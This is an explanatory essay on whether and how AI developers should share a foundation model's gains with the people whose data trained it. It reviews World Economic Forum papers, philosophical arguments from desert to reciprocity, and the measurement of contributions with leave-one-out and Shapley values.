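# Sharing the Benefits of Foundation Models with the People Whose Data Trained Them

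## What does it mean to share a model's benefits with the people behind its data?

Benefit sharing in AI means returning part of what a model yields to the people or communities whose data trained it. The return can be money, access, ownership or a say in decisions. The idea predates AI, and bioethicists have argued for decades over what companies owe the people whose tissue samples and genetic information they use, as Hanley, Yeh and colleagues recount in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026). Writers and journalists raised a similar complaint when chatbots came onto the market, and the argument now extends to speech, medical records and ordinary online activity.

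Imagine a woman whose language has about 40,000 speakers. Ten years ago she recorded twelve hours of stories for a university archive. A company on another continent downloads the archive, adds it to a very large collection of audio and trains a speech model, which it sells. She is a contributor, meaning a person whose work, speech, records or online activity is in a model's training data, whether or not they agreed.

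### From recordings to a product

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. Most older systems did a single job. To build one that detected epileptic seizures, for example, developers needed recordings in which experts had marked each stretch as "seizure" or "non-seizure". Foundation models first learn from unlabelled data, in a stage called pretraining. Hanley and colleagues explain that, for brain recordings, developers hide a short stretch of a long signal and have the model predict it from what comes before and after, tens of thousands of times. Speech models can learn from audio in much the same way. Some of the hidden pieces come from the woman's stories, and after each round of predictions the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The company's product is this set of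 numbers, which her stories helped to set but which does not contain them as separate files.

Adaptation, the next stage, can take very little data. BrainWave, a model of brain signals, needed only five examples to detect early-stage Alzheimer's disease accurately. So a company may pay fairly for a small, well-documented adaptation dataset while most of the model's ability comes from pretraining data whose contributors received nothing.

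Data is also only one input. In *AME* (2026), Shi, Pei and colleagues propose a way to divide revenue in generative AI markets. They count training data, base models, fine-tuning and users' prompts as separate contributions, and say the fair allocation of data value is largely unexplored.

### Where the income arises

Individuals pay for a model by subscription, while businesses pay for metered access, usually by the amount of text or audio they send through it. Some companies buy a licence to build the model into their own products. The developer also becomes worth more, which enriches its shareholders even in a year without profits.

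These sums can differ widely. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Non-cash charges made up $72.4 billion of the loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing for a stock-market listing, attributes the loss to the rising value of Anthropic's stock, which forced the company to revalue notes it had issued. It puts cash flow for the same six months at positive $3.9 billion.

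A revenue share is a payment set as a percentage of what a model or product earns. A one percent revenue share would have brought contributors $163 million, while one percent of profit would have brought them nothing because the company reported a loss. Contributors who owned stock would have gained from the event that caused the loss, but they would have had little control because seven founders keep 50.1 percent of the vote.

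### The World Economic Forum's three claims

The World Economic Forum's *Data Equity* (2023), a briefing paper published that October, brings together claims that go well beyond a fee for data. The Forum is the Geneva-based organisation known for its annual meeting in Davos. One of its expert councils wrote the paper, with members from universities, civil society and companies such as Mastercard, Google and Palantir. According to a disclaimer, the findings do not necessarily represent the Forum's views.

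The council divides fairness in data into three stages:

- Input data equity concerns the data that goes in: whether it represents people fairly, whether they gave informed consent, and whether contributors and annotators received "just compensation".
- Algorithmic data equity concerns the design of the system that interprets the data, chiefly its biases and its opacity.
- Output data equity is the council's term for fairness in the tangible effects of a model, including the benefits that arise from it.

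A single payment can settle compensation at the input stage, because it is a price for supplying something. All three of the council's larger claims are at the output stage, so they depend on what the model goes on to earn or do.

Co-ownership is the most ambitious way to share benefits. The council speaks of "asserting co-ownership rights over the AI system". Co-ownership here means a lasting property right in a model or its developer, which may carry income, votes or both. The woman would keep such a right even after the company replaced her recordings with better ones, and the right would gain value with the business even if the product never worked in her language. The paper does not specify whether she would own part of the foundation model, the speech product built on it, or the company.

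A share in later improvements is narrower. The council wants contributors to benefit as developers refine a system. Say the archive had paid the woman $200 on the day of the recording. If version four of the product is far better than version one and earns many times more, that flat fee gives her none of the increase. A revenue share would give her some of it, and it need not come with a vote or a property right. But version four may owe its quality to new chips, new engineers or the corrections of paying users, and the paper does not address whether she should share in those gains too.

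The remaining claim is for communities rather than individuals. When data from one region mainly improves systems that entities elsewhere control, the council wants the benefits shared with the "originating communities". An originating community is a group, such as a people, a language community or a region, from which an identifiable body of training data comes. A free speech recogniser for the schools in the woman's district could satisfy this claim, even if she received nothing herself. The claim would no longer apply if the developer were a cooperative in her own region, but the case for co-ownership or a share in improvements would be unchanged.

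An invented example shows how much the payout depends on the rule for sharing revenue. Suppose a product earns $100 million a year and was trained on one million hours of audio, including 300 hours in one language, 12 of them from one speaker. If the company sets aside 1% of its revenue and divides it by the hour, she gets $12 a year, and all the recorded speakers of her language together get $300. If sales in her language bring in $200,000 and the company instead returns a tenth of that to the community, the community gets $20,000 from the same recordings. Neither rule is obviously right, and hours are a rough substitute for data attribution, which estimates how much particular training data affected a model or one of its outputs.

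The council makes these claims in three short paragraphs and offers very little argument for them. It writes that contributors "deserve" to share in the profits and "have the right" to influence how the system is used and governed, but it doesn't base either claim on labour, property, fairness or anything else. It doesn't specify a rate, who would pay or what body would hold the co-ownership right. Its suggestions for developers are audits, transparency and feedback channels. The council later writes that foundation models draw on data of broad and often ambiguous origin, and that it is hard to pinpoint specific data in them. It raises this as an obstacle to correcting errors and bias, but it is just as much an obstacle to working out whom to pay. The paper does meet its stated aims, which were to provide a shared vocabulary and a first list of concerns.

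The World Economic Forum published two follow-ups in 2024. *Defining Data Equity* (2024), a short statement from June, named the idea "data value equity", meaning the distribution of value to the individuals and communities that contributed data, and called for ensuring that everyone can benefit from value made with data they supplied. *Advancing Data Equity* (2024), published in September, built a longer framework on Te Mana o te Raraunga, a Māori model of how traditional knowledge-keepers decide whether to share what they know. The framework groups ten characteristics under data, purpose and people, and makes benefit sharing a separate step in the life of a dataset. Organisations should ask whether benefits reach people equitably and whether they have considered data subjects' right to a share. The suggested actions include letting Indigenous peoples determine the benefits of their data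 and paying community members a living wage for their time and expertise.

The living wage is the most concrete item in any of the three papers, but it is pay for work, so it is closer to the input stage than to a share of what a model earns. The September paper no longer includes co-ownership of the AI system. It includes a question about ownership of data instead, which is a much weaker form of ownership once someone else has trained a model on that data. The council calls the whole a "framework for inquiry" and says it does not want to prescribe, and none of its six case studies shows contributors receiving part of a model's income. The page of its successor, the World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Data Frontiers*, still lists "fair benefit sharing" as a question.

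### Who the contributors are

The council writes of "data subjects and contributors" as if they were one group. They supplied different things on different terms.

Authors and artists have the strongest legal claim because copyright covers their work. The New York Times, Getty Images and several authors have sued developers for copyright infringement. Some creators also receive money through what *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) calls a pay-to-train model. The paper's example is the fund that the stock-image company Shutterstock runs for its contributors. The paper also warns that separate deals between developers and data providers can leave out many independent creators.

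Platform users supply posts, reviews and ratings, mostly without thinking of them as works. Their data often reaches the developer through an aggregator, meaning a platform, publisher or label that holds many people's data and can license it. When the aggregator sells the data, it keeps all the money unless it chooses, or has promised, to pass some on to the users.

Patients originally provided their data on different terms. Researchers and hospitals recorded them for treatment or study, and recruitment materials typically presented participation as a contribution to science or to better care. Copyright does not cover a brain scan, and in *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990) a court denied a patient property rights in his own tissue. Hanley and colleagues accept that ruling as law but do not think it answers the moral question. They also point out that one person's brain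 patterns could not support an AI system, but recordings from tens of thousands of people can support a very valuable one.

Speakers of a language are in a somewhat similar position. The woman may have rights in her telling of a story, but her individual claim is weak because nobody owns the sounds and grammar that a model extracts from it, and another fluent speaker could have supplied much the same. The community is the more natural claimant because its speakers are much harder to replace as a group.

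Paid annotators have already agreed to a price for their work. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), a study of outsourced data work, sorts their tasks into generating data, labelling it and judging a system's output; one task offered $2.50 for a picture of the worker's glasses prescription. Such work is mostly fragmented and paid by the piece, according to *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which compares data workers in four countries. It can be hard for outsiders to tell who did the work, and *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scores developers on whether they disclose where people collect, label, clean or validate data and who employs them. The 2023 Forum paper can be read either way on whether annotators are owed more than their piece rate, because it lists them under compensation at the input stage but adds that everyone who contributes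 to a system's development deserves part of the profits.

One person can belong to several of these groups. If the company hired the woman to transcribe her own stories, she would be both a speaker and an annotator, but it would pay her only for annotating.

### What can come back

The simplest benefit to share is cash, which may be a flat fee, a share of revenue, or statutory remuneration, a payment the law requires for a use that the rightsholder cannot forbid. Another is access, meaning free or cheap use of what the data helped to build. Hanley and colleagues mention special access for academics, subsidised prices in under-resourced settings and shared infrastructure. For 40,000 speakers, software that finally works in their language may be worth much more than $300 a year.

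Ownership lasts longer than either and carries more risk, since a stake in a failed company pays nothing. A say in decisions could mean a seat on a board or a veto over certain uses. The community that the data comes from can also set terms of use before sharing it, by writing a community licence. These licences often require consent or a return of benefits.

These forms are poor substitutes for one another. Hanley and colleagues separate an economic question, who captures the value, from a "dignitarian" one about respect, bodily integrity and collective self-determination. They advise against making individual payment the default for brain data, because they argue that it risks treating bodies and health histories as income-generating assets and may pressure marginalised people to sell data they would otherwise keep private. Recorded speech falls somewhere in between. The woman might welcome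 payment for her comic stories but be appalled to receive it for a funeral lament.

### Consent, privacy and bias

Collecting data carelessly can cause several problems at once, which is probably why people so often confuse benefit sharing with consent, privacy and bias. These issues are easy to tell apart in the woman's case.

A patient may have signed a form ten years ago that allowed "future research" on her recordings. Hanley and colleagues argue that such forms used to have a fairly definite meaning, because a dataset with seizure labels could only be used to build tools for detecting seizures. A general-purpose model removes that limit, since the same pretrained system might be used in a clinic or in a product that monitors employees' stress. But fixing consent would not give the patient a share of the benefits. A company could explain everything, get a new signature and pay her nothing.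 It could also pay her well for recordings she would never have agreed to release.

Privacy is separate again, because her voice identifies her however much she earns from it.

Bias is harder to separate from benefit sharing. If the product makes twice as many errors in a contributor's language as in English, the obvious remedy is to ask the same speakers for more recordings. The World Economic Forum's council concedes that wider inclusion can bring heightened surveillance. When the errors fall, the developer can describe the improvement both as a correction of bias and as a benefit returned to the community. But calling it a returned benefit seems weak if the speakers then have to pay for a subscription.

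Better individual control would also fail to cover everyone with something at stake. *Data Solidarity* (2022), a white paper by Prainsack and colleagues on sharing the gains and harms of digital practices, argues that individual control over data remains important but is not sufficient, and that societies need to share both the benefits and the risks. The woman's neighbours never recorded anything or signed a form, but a fraudster can still phone them using a convincing synthetic voice in their language.

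## Why would supplying data entitle anyone to a share?

The World Economic Forum's council wrote that contributors "deserve" a share but gave no reason. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have offered at least five reasons, which lead to different conclusions about whom developers owe and how much. The arguments rest on different premises, so an objection that defeats one often does not apply to the others.

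### Labour and desert

John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that people own their labour, and that someone who mixes it with a thing nobody owns comes to own the thing. If you pick wild apples they are yours, at least while enough good ones remain for others. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025), a paper on copyright in AI outputs, describes the version that copyright lawyers use as a "labor-desert" theory, under which creators have a right to the fruits of their exertion. Applied to training data, the argument runs:

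1. People deserve the fruits of their labour, in proportion to what it adds.
2. Part of what a model can do comes from the labour of contributors.
3. Contributors therefore deserve part of what the model yields.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier proposed in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that people should receive small payments for what they contribute online. Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues made the economic case in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018). They argued that companies treat user data as capital the companies create by observing people, which neglects users' part in creating it. They looked to competition, regulation and a "data labor movement" to restore the balance, according to an abstract in The Living Library's *social media users of the world unite*.

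Even if the argument works, it gives contributors only part of the product. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* asks whether the labour in a picture from the image generator Midjourney is that of the user, the engineers, or the "innumerable creators" whose work trained it. The paper is mainly about users and concludes that they can own only what they made themselves, such as the prompt. The same limit applies to contributors. The woman who recorded twelve hours of stories could claim something for them, but not the whole speech product, because engineers and thousands of other speakers worked on it too. The Prindle Institute's *Who Should Own the Products of Generative AI?* similarly gives both the program's makers and the data's makers at least a partial claim.

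Hardly anyone made their data in order to train a model, which is a serious problem for the second premise. Someone scrolling through a feed is not working in any usual sense. In *Are We Horses?*, Kim and Vincent (2026) ask whether users of digital platforms are more like workers who help create value or like horses that leave manure behind. They conclude that scrolling, clicking and solving the picture puzzles that keep bots out of websites can be "a thin form of labor". The remedies they favour include data unions, data strikes and stronger rights to move data between services, according to Miller's summary from Carnegie Mellon University, *New Research Challenges Tech Giants to Recognize Users as Laborers, Not Byproducts*.

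Labour that takes little effort is a weak basis for claiming to deserve a share. Even copyright law, which was influenced considerably by Locke, protects only creative labour, not mere effort. Kim and Vincent partly avoid this problem by saying that the key issue is whether a platform's terms are fair, not who owns the data. Their argument is about bargaining power. Labour law protects workers largely because they bargain from a weak position, and so does a user who must accept a platform's terms or leave, however little effort a click takes.

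The objection is much weaker against deliberate works. A studio has to pay for the film rights to a novel even if the novelist never thought of cinema. The woman told her stories with skill and for an audience, so they were not a by-product, even though that audience was an archive.

Developers also work, and what they supply is scarce. *Collective ownership of AI* (Furendal, 2024), a philosophical chapter on whether the public should own the technology, cites an estimate that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $190 million in 2023, compared with about $900 for the company's Transformer model of 2017. Another estimate, which includes chips and salaries, is $630 million. Raw data also needs cleaning and labelling, and developers pay people to correct a model's answers. Without all this, the woman's archive would not have been turned into a model.

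But one expensive input doesn't make the others free. Copyhype, a blog that argues for copyright owners, points out that engineers draw salaries, chip makers sell their chips and power companies charge for electricity, and nobody questions their right to. According to an April 2025 position paper reported in The Skeptic's *Generative AI is only a threat to writers if they're not paid*, paying for the time that went into the training texts, even at very low rates, could cost a hundred to a thousand times as much as all other AI operations combined.

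That estimate measures effort, but market prices mostly depend on how hard something is to replace, and one person's data is usually so easy to replace that its price is close to zero. The desert argument supports paying something, but it doesn't establish which measure to use, and the possible payments range from trivial to ruinous.

### Fair play

H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, argued in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955) that cooperation can create obligations of its own. When people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict them, those who keep the rules have a right to similar restraint from anyone who benefits. The American philosopher John Rawls developed this into a duty of fair play, and added that the scheme must be just and that the person must have accepted its benefits willingly. Neither was writing about data, but the argument carries over:

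1. Anyone who willingly takes the benefits of a fair joint effort owes the participants a fair part in it.
2. Much of the open web is such an effort.
3. Developers willingly take its benefits when they train models.
4. Developers therefore owe the participants a fair part in the effort.

Huang and Siddarth (2023), in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, describe many kinds of cooperation that could support the second premise. Their "digital commons" are the information resources that people build and use together online, and the infrastructure that supports them. Volunteers edit Wikipedia, programmers maintain open-source software, and non-profits such as Common Crawl keep public copies of web pages. Users of the discussion site Reddit have helped even by voting on posts, because OpenAI used the scores to select text for the dataset behind its GPT models. Botero Arcila, in *Who Owns Generative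 AI Training Data?*, applies the complaint to journalism: if chatbots compete with newspapers while relying on millions of their articles, developers are free-riding on the newspapers' investment.

Developers seek out the data they train on, so Robert Nozick's objection to the fair-play principle doesn't apply here, though it is a good objection to many other uses of the principle. Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people cannot create a debt by thrusting benefits on others. If your neighbours broadcast music in the street and you enjoy it from your window, you don't owe them a day at the microphone. Developers, however, send out crawlers, programs that copy web pages, to fetch what they want. The benefit is most clearly not thrust on them when they ignore a site's instructions to get it. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir,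 2026) cites a report that 30% of web scrapes violate explicit instructions in robots.txt, the file that lists where crawlers may go on a site.

Non-rivalry is a harder problem. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others, as with a sandwich. A recorded story is non-rival, because after the company copies the woman's archive, the archive still holds every recording and a second company can copy them too. So it is not obvious that the copying wronged anybody. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024) criticises the Lockean idea that any unpaid use is free-riding. Everyday examples support this criticism, since people enjoy their neighbours' gardens and use old scientific discoveries without owing anything.

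Fair play can be violated even when nobody loses anything, however. A passenger who dodges the fare on a half-empty train takes nobody's seat, but the others can still complain that they paid and he did not. Copying an article leaves the original intact, but it can still harm the newspaper indirectly if readers ask a chatbot instead of visiting its site. Macpherson and Tumadóttir, who work for the advocacy group Public Knowledge and for Creative Commons, describe an old bargain in which creators and publishers supplied content and platforms gave them credit and sent them visitors in return. They report that the number of visitors sent back for each page crawled has fallen sharply.

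The second premise limits the argument most. Wikipedia is a joint effort with shared rules and a shared purpose, but a brain scan and a stranger's holiday photographs are not part of any such effort. Even where the principle applies, the debt is an odd basis for royalties. A Wikipedia reader who feels obliged to do their part might correct an article or donate, but would not pay each editor. The natural return from a developer would likewise be to follow the site's rules and help maintain it. Huang and Siddarth propose a similar approach, with norms or rules under which developers contribute high-quality datasets to the commons.

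### Exploitation and unjust enrichment

Exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of their weak position, which can happen even when they agree and gain something. The argument about data assumes that a company exploits people if it uses its stronger position to obtain terms they would refuse in a fair negotiation, and that platforms have obtained training data on such terms. If both assumptions are true, platforms owe better terms to their users, including those who clicked "agree".

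Furendal's example is Stack Overflow, a site where programmers have answered one another's questions since 2008. The company sold AI developers access to these answers, and when contributors complained, it pointed to a clause in its terms of service that made their answers its property. Furendal thinks users could reasonably reply that many of them accepted the terms without the information a fair contract requires, because they could not have known their answers would be used this way. Critics use the term "data colonialism" when the people with little bargaining power live in poor countries and the company is based in a rich one.

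Unjust enrichment is a legal doctrine with a similar moral idea behind it, and it doesn't require a weaker party. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan (2025), in *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment*, apply it to AI training:

1. Someone who gains from another person's work, without wrongdoing but also without paying or receiving a gift, owes a fair price.
2. Developers gain from contributors' work without paying.
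3. Contributors did not give the work away or waive payment.
4. Developers therefore owe them a fair price.

They explain the doctrine with two cases. In one, Bob faints in the street and Dr Alice saves his life. Bob owes her the market price of her treatment, even though he neither stole from her nor agreed to pay. In the other, a homeowner installs security cameras, which also make the neighbours safer. The neighbours owe nothing, because the homeowner knew they would benefit and went ahead without asking for money, which the law treats as something like a gift.

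Much therefore depends on whether people who posted their work online resemble the homeowner. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan give three reasons to think they don't. Other people uploaded some of the work without asking its creators. Creators who did publish their work had not agreed to every use, least of all a very profitable one that could put them out of business. And most of them published before anyone expected this kind of training. In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), every creative worker in the sample wanted compensation for training on their work, either through employment or as an extra payment. But this is little evidence of what people who write other kinds of material, such as restaurant reviews, want.

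The argument about timing gets weaker every year, because someone who posts a story in 2026 can hardly be surprised that a developer might train on it. It is weaker still for work under a free licence, which permits reuse in advance. Molly White, who writes the newsletter *Citation Needed*, argues that if every reuser had to negotiate with the creator, only people with the time, money and bargaining power to do so could reuse the work, which would defeat the purpose of such licences. An explicit free licence seems about as clear a waiver as a person can give, provided the developer meets its conditions.

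Another problem with the comparison is that the doctrine requires a gain at the claimant's expense, and copying non-rival data causes its creator no direct loss. Dr Alice spent her time because Bob fainted, but the novelist would have written the book anyway, much as the homeowner would have bought the cameras.

The best reply is that people lose income later, when the model competes with those whose data trained it. Precel, McDonald and colleagues (2024), in *A Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, distinguish losing control of and payment for existing work from losing paid work in future. They estimate that writing by American Jews is over-represented by about 2 to 6.5 times in important training datasets, so both losses may fall unevenly. They also recall the case of Henrietta Lacks, an African-American woman whose cells were taken by researchers without her knowledge and became the basis of many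 medical advances. Her descendants reached a settlement with a biotechnology company that they accused of unjust enrichment. A settlement sets no precedent, but it suggests that the company took the claim seriously. The argument about competition is strongest for illustrators and translators, and much weaker for patients, because they do not earn their living from brain scans.

#### People also learn without paying

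A novelist reads hundreds of other people's books, learns from their techniques and owes the authors nothing beyond the price of a copy. In *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, Perault (2026) defends the same freedom for AI training. The article appeared on the site of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Perault argues that people who can lawfully access information may analyse and build on it, and that restricting access to public information would hurt startups and further concentrate the market.

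Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan argue that creators expect other people to learn from their work and so waive payment for it, but never considered that machines would learn from it too. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a separate right over AI training because AI systems can process vast amounts of material.

Philosophers have looked for a difference in kind, as well as in scale, between a person reading a work and a model training on it. James McIntyre's *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026) considers giving creators rights as strong as patents. A human reader's right to freedom of thought would usually outweigh such rights. A model has no right to freedom of thought because it has no moral status, so the creators' rights would stand. McIntyre doubts that creators have rights this strong and prefers a comparison with art galleries. A gallery may let visitors look but forbid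 cameras, and a website may likewise admit readers but block crawlers.

Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, objects that this protects the owner of the gallery and not the artist. Most artists depend on large platforms and cannot negotiate with them, and Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007. Bozenhard's alternative is "inspirational responsibility". Creative life depends on our praising or blaming human creators for how they use other people's work, or asking them for their reasons, and we cannot do this with a model.

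The difference is real, but it doesn't by itself show that contributors should be paid. Developers are answerable for what they train on, even if their models are not. Bozenhard worries that responsibility would then be spread too widely, but this seems less of a problem when one company chose the dataset. Bozenhard also leaves open what property right would follow. Scale is probably the more useful difference. A model can serve millions of customers at once, while a novelist who learned from five hundred others is one more competitor. This is a reason to treat training differently from a person's learning, though it is strongest where the model takes the contributors' customers.

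#### A price, not a stake

Dr Alice receives the usual fee for treating Bob whether or not he survives, and she has no claim on what he later earns. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan want data contributors to be paid on the same basis. They prefer a liability rule, which lets others use something if they pay a price set by a court, to a property rule, which lets the owner refuse. Their reason is that a developer could never bargain with so many people.

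The court would try to imagine the deal the two sides would have made. By definition, the price would have to be low enough for training to continue, which rules out anything like the full labour cost in The Skeptic's report. This limit on the price also makes unjust enrichment a poor basis for a revenue share that grows with the product, and an even worse basis for co-ownership.

### Common inheritance

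Thomas Paine, the eighteenth-century political writer, argued that the earth is the common property of humanity, so anyone who takes land into private ownership owes compensation to everybody else. He proposed a grant to every person at the age of 21. Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly extended the idea from land to knowledge in *Unjust Deserts* (2008). Most present wealth, they argued, depends on what earlier generations discovered, so the people who now collect it deserve much less of it than they think. Furendal applies this line of thought to AI, and the US senator Bernie Sanders has used it too:

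1. The knowledge and culture in training data are a common inheritance.
2. Those who turn a common inheritance into private profit owe everyone else compensation.
3. Developers turn this inheritance into private profit.
4. Developers therefore owe everyone a share.

The argument has the advantage of covering the work of dead authors, anonymous posts and the rules of grammar without anyone having to trace each contribution to a person. Huang and Siddarth also start from the commons but are more cautious. They write that much of a model's value comes from the commons and that its makers may capture a disproportionate part of the profits, but they leave open how far public data creates an obligation to the people who made it.

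Huang and Siddarth also see problems with the obvious remedies. It is unclear whether a tax should fall on the company that trains a model or the one that sells a product built on it. Payments to individuals would reward people for spending more time online. Stricter copyright might lead large publishers to rewrite their contracts to acquire the training rights themselves. They suggest instead offering ownership stakes or governance rights in return for feedback and specialist data that improve an existing model. This is easier to run because the developer knows who supplied what, but it would leave out nearly all the people the question is about, those whose data went into pretraining.

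Non-rivalry is a bigger problem here than it was for fair play. Fencing a field keeps the neighbours out, but a scraped website is still open to the next visitor. Furendal illustrates the objection with a hydroelectric plant on a stream. The company owns the electricity because it built the plant, and the water flows on for anyone who wants to build another. Huang and Siddarth are not quite consistent on this point, since they define commons as rival resources but later describe digital goods as non-rivalrous.

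Furendal replies that developers took the data during an opportunity that will not recur. The internet held an abundance of human writing until around 2022, and AI-generated text has since mixed with it. Models that train on the output of other models may deteriorate, an effect known as model collapse. But developers have built far stronger models since Furendal wrote in 2024, so a shortage of human text has not stopped progress. The reply also shows only that the first companies obtained the data on favorable terms, not that they excluded anyone else from it.

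Macpherson and Tumadóttir use the term "extractive enclosure" for AI companies signing exclusive licensing contracts for data that used to be more widely available, with some suing other AI firms to secure it. This is much closer to fencing off land than ordinary scraping is, so the comparison with Paine's land works well for enclosure but doesn't cover scraping.

A defender can also drop the claim that anyone lost access. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, whom Furendal quotes, regards the taxes that fund a basic income as fees that producers pay for the privilege of using what everyone has received. This version avoids the objection, but it applies to film studios and drug companies as well as to AI developers, since they too build on inherited knowledge. It therefore supports a general tax on large gains better than a special debt for training data. Furendal also accepts that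 the argument shows only that developers should compensate people, not that the public should own the models.

Another objection is that the public already gets its share, because many models are cheap or free to use. This is a poor answer to the novelist, since someone who has never written anything gets the same free account. It is a much better answer to the inheritance argument, because if developers owe everyone, a useful product for everyone might be a reasonable way to meet that obligation. Huang and Siddarth accept that users will probably gain and that some users contributed data, but they don't think this settles whether developers owe direct compensation.

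A lot depends on who can use the product. In an example from *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), a developer trains a medical system on records from public hospitals in poorer areas, and private clinics then use it for wealthier patients. The public hospitals' patients take the privacy risk, while the clinics' patients get better care. Free access would also mean little to the woman's neighbours if the speech product didn't handle their language. And a company can start charging whenever it likes.

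### Reciprocity

The last argument looks forward:

1. Developers and the public both need people to keep publishing good new work.
2. People will publish less if others take most of the gains.
3. Developers should therefore return enough to keep people publishing.

*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that creators see developers scrape their work, or publishers license it without their consent, and that contributions of new high-quality data will decline if creators have no real incentive to participate. Huang and Siddarth describe one way this could happen. People who get answers from a chatbot may stop visiting the sites the answers came from, and so stop contributing to them. Programmers may also become less willing to release their code.

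Publishers and creators are already protecting themselves with licences, lawsuits and technical blocks. Macpherson and Tumadóttir call this "defensive enclosure". They report a measurable fall in the openness and availability of online information, and say people are more likely to hold back content when it is valuable.

This is a strong reason for policy, but it doesn't show that anyone has a right to a share. The woman made her recordings ten years ago. If she doesn't plan to make more, a developer gains nothing by paying her, except perhaps a better reputation with other speakers. The case for paying anyone would also weaken if developers learned to manage without new human data. The second premise won't hold for everyone, either. Many people write online for pleasure, for recognition or to help strangers, and Huang and Siddarth concede that AI tools might lead some of them to create more.

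Payment may even make the problem worse if it goes only to those who can restrict access to their work. Macpherson and Tumadóttir fear a new bargain that benefits large developers and rights holders but excludes everyone else. A defender of reciprocity can answer that the return need not be money. A link that brings readers back to a volunteer's website may do more to keep it going than a few cents would, and it doesn't require a paywall.

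### When payment is itself the problem

A different kind of objection is that some things seem wrong to sell even at a good price. Someone can hold this view and still agree that developers owe contributors a great deal. Hanley and colleagues object in this way to paying individuals for brain data, arguing that it turns health histories into assets and puts pressure on marginalised people. They add that the idea of an owned commodity has been a poor fit for stored tissue and genetic samples.

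But they think people who contribute brain data keep some claim when a company profits from it, because the data is arguably an extension of a person's bodily identity. Research grants, national health systems and charities provided much of the money for the datasets, so they ask whether some of the value should go back to the institutions and communities that produced the data. They point to collective arrangements such as data trusts, in which an organization manages data on behalf of the people it came from. They want developers to state what they will give back, in terms an auditor could check.

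The worry about pressure on poor people is reasonable, but it is not enough to rule out paying individuals. If the company will use the recordings anyway, refusing to pay a patient does not make the use more respectful, and a patient who needs the money may find the refusal condescending. The objection is stronger against payment that induces people to hand over new data than against compensation for data a company already has.

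Letting individuals license cultural works is also a problem. A singer who could license a sacred song could sell something that the whole community regards as its own. Paying the community instead avoids this only if its members have a fair way to decide whether to sell, and they may decide not to.

### Where the arguments conflict

Suppose a developer sets aside $10 million. Under the desert argument, a prolific novelist should receive more than the woman with twelve hours of stories, and her neighbours should receive nothing. Under the inheritance argument, the neighbours have the same claim as the novelist. An equal division among eight billion people would give each of them about an eighth of a cent, so in practice the money would have to fund something public. Under the reciprocity argument, most of it should go to people who are deciding whether to publish next year.

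The arguments from desert and inheritance still conflict when combined. If inherited knowledge reduces what developers deserve, it also reduces what the novelist deserves, because she did not invent her language or the novel as a form. A contributor who uses the inheritance argument against the company will therefore find it hard to argue that she deserves more than everyone else.

| Argument | Whom developers owe | How much | In what form |
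|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and desert | Individuals whose work improved the model | In proportion to contribution, with very different sums for effort and market value | Individual payments, including a revenue share |
| Fair play | Participants in a joint effort such as Wikipedia | A fair part of the upkeep | Datasets, tools or funding for shared resources, and respect for the effort's rules |
| Exploitation and unjust enrichment | Contributors who neither gave their work away nor agreed to fair terms | A fair price, without a claim on later profits | A fee that a court sets, or better terms through collective bargaining |
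| Common inheritance | Everyone, including people who contributed nothing | A part of the gains that rest on inherited knowledge, with no agreed rate | A tax that funds grants or a basic income, or perhaps free access |
| Reciprocity | People and organisations that might otherwise stop publishing | Enough to keep them publishing | Payment, credit or visitors to their sites |

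## Can a contributor's share be measured?

Under the desert argument, contributors should be paid in proportion to what their work adds to a model, which requires measuring each contribution. Suppose a developer can train on three archives, A, B and C. A and B are duplicates, so the model earns $60 with either or both. C covers different material and adds $40 regardless of which other archives the developer uses, so the model earns $100 with all three.

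### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The simplest test is to remove one archive and see how much the model loses. If N stands for all the archives and v for what the model earns with a given set of them, then:

leave-one-out value of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

Removing either A or B alone doesn't reduce earnings, because the other is still there. A and B are therefore each valued at zero and C at $40, which leaves $60 of the earnings credited to nobody. Yet a developer that lost both A and B would lose more than half its income.

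One person's data can therefore add almost nothing even when the whole dataset is indispensable. Suppose the woman who recorded her stories was one of 25 speakers who each gave the archive twelve hours, and a speech model learns the language about as well from 24 speakers as from 25. Each speaker's leave-one-out value is close to zero, but if all 25 withheld their recordings, the company would have no product to sell in that language. If the company negotiated with each speaker separately, it could truthfully tell each one that their recordings made almost no difference.

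Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, proposed a different rule in 1953. To apply it here, suppose the archives arrive one at a time. Each archive's share is the average of what it adds on arrival, taken over every possible order. Three archives can arrive in six orders. A comes before B in three of them and adds $60 each time. In the other three it adds nothing, so its average is $30. B gets $30 for the same reason. C always adds $40, so it gets $40, and the three shares add up to the whole $100.

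With n contributors, the Shapley value of contributor i is:

φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S that excludes i, and s is the number of members in S. The fraction is the proportion of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the last bracket is the value i then adds. For A, the empty group has a weight of 1/3 and the group containing only C has a weight of 1/6. A adds $60 to each of these groups and nothing to any group that contains B, so A's share is $20 + $10 = $30.

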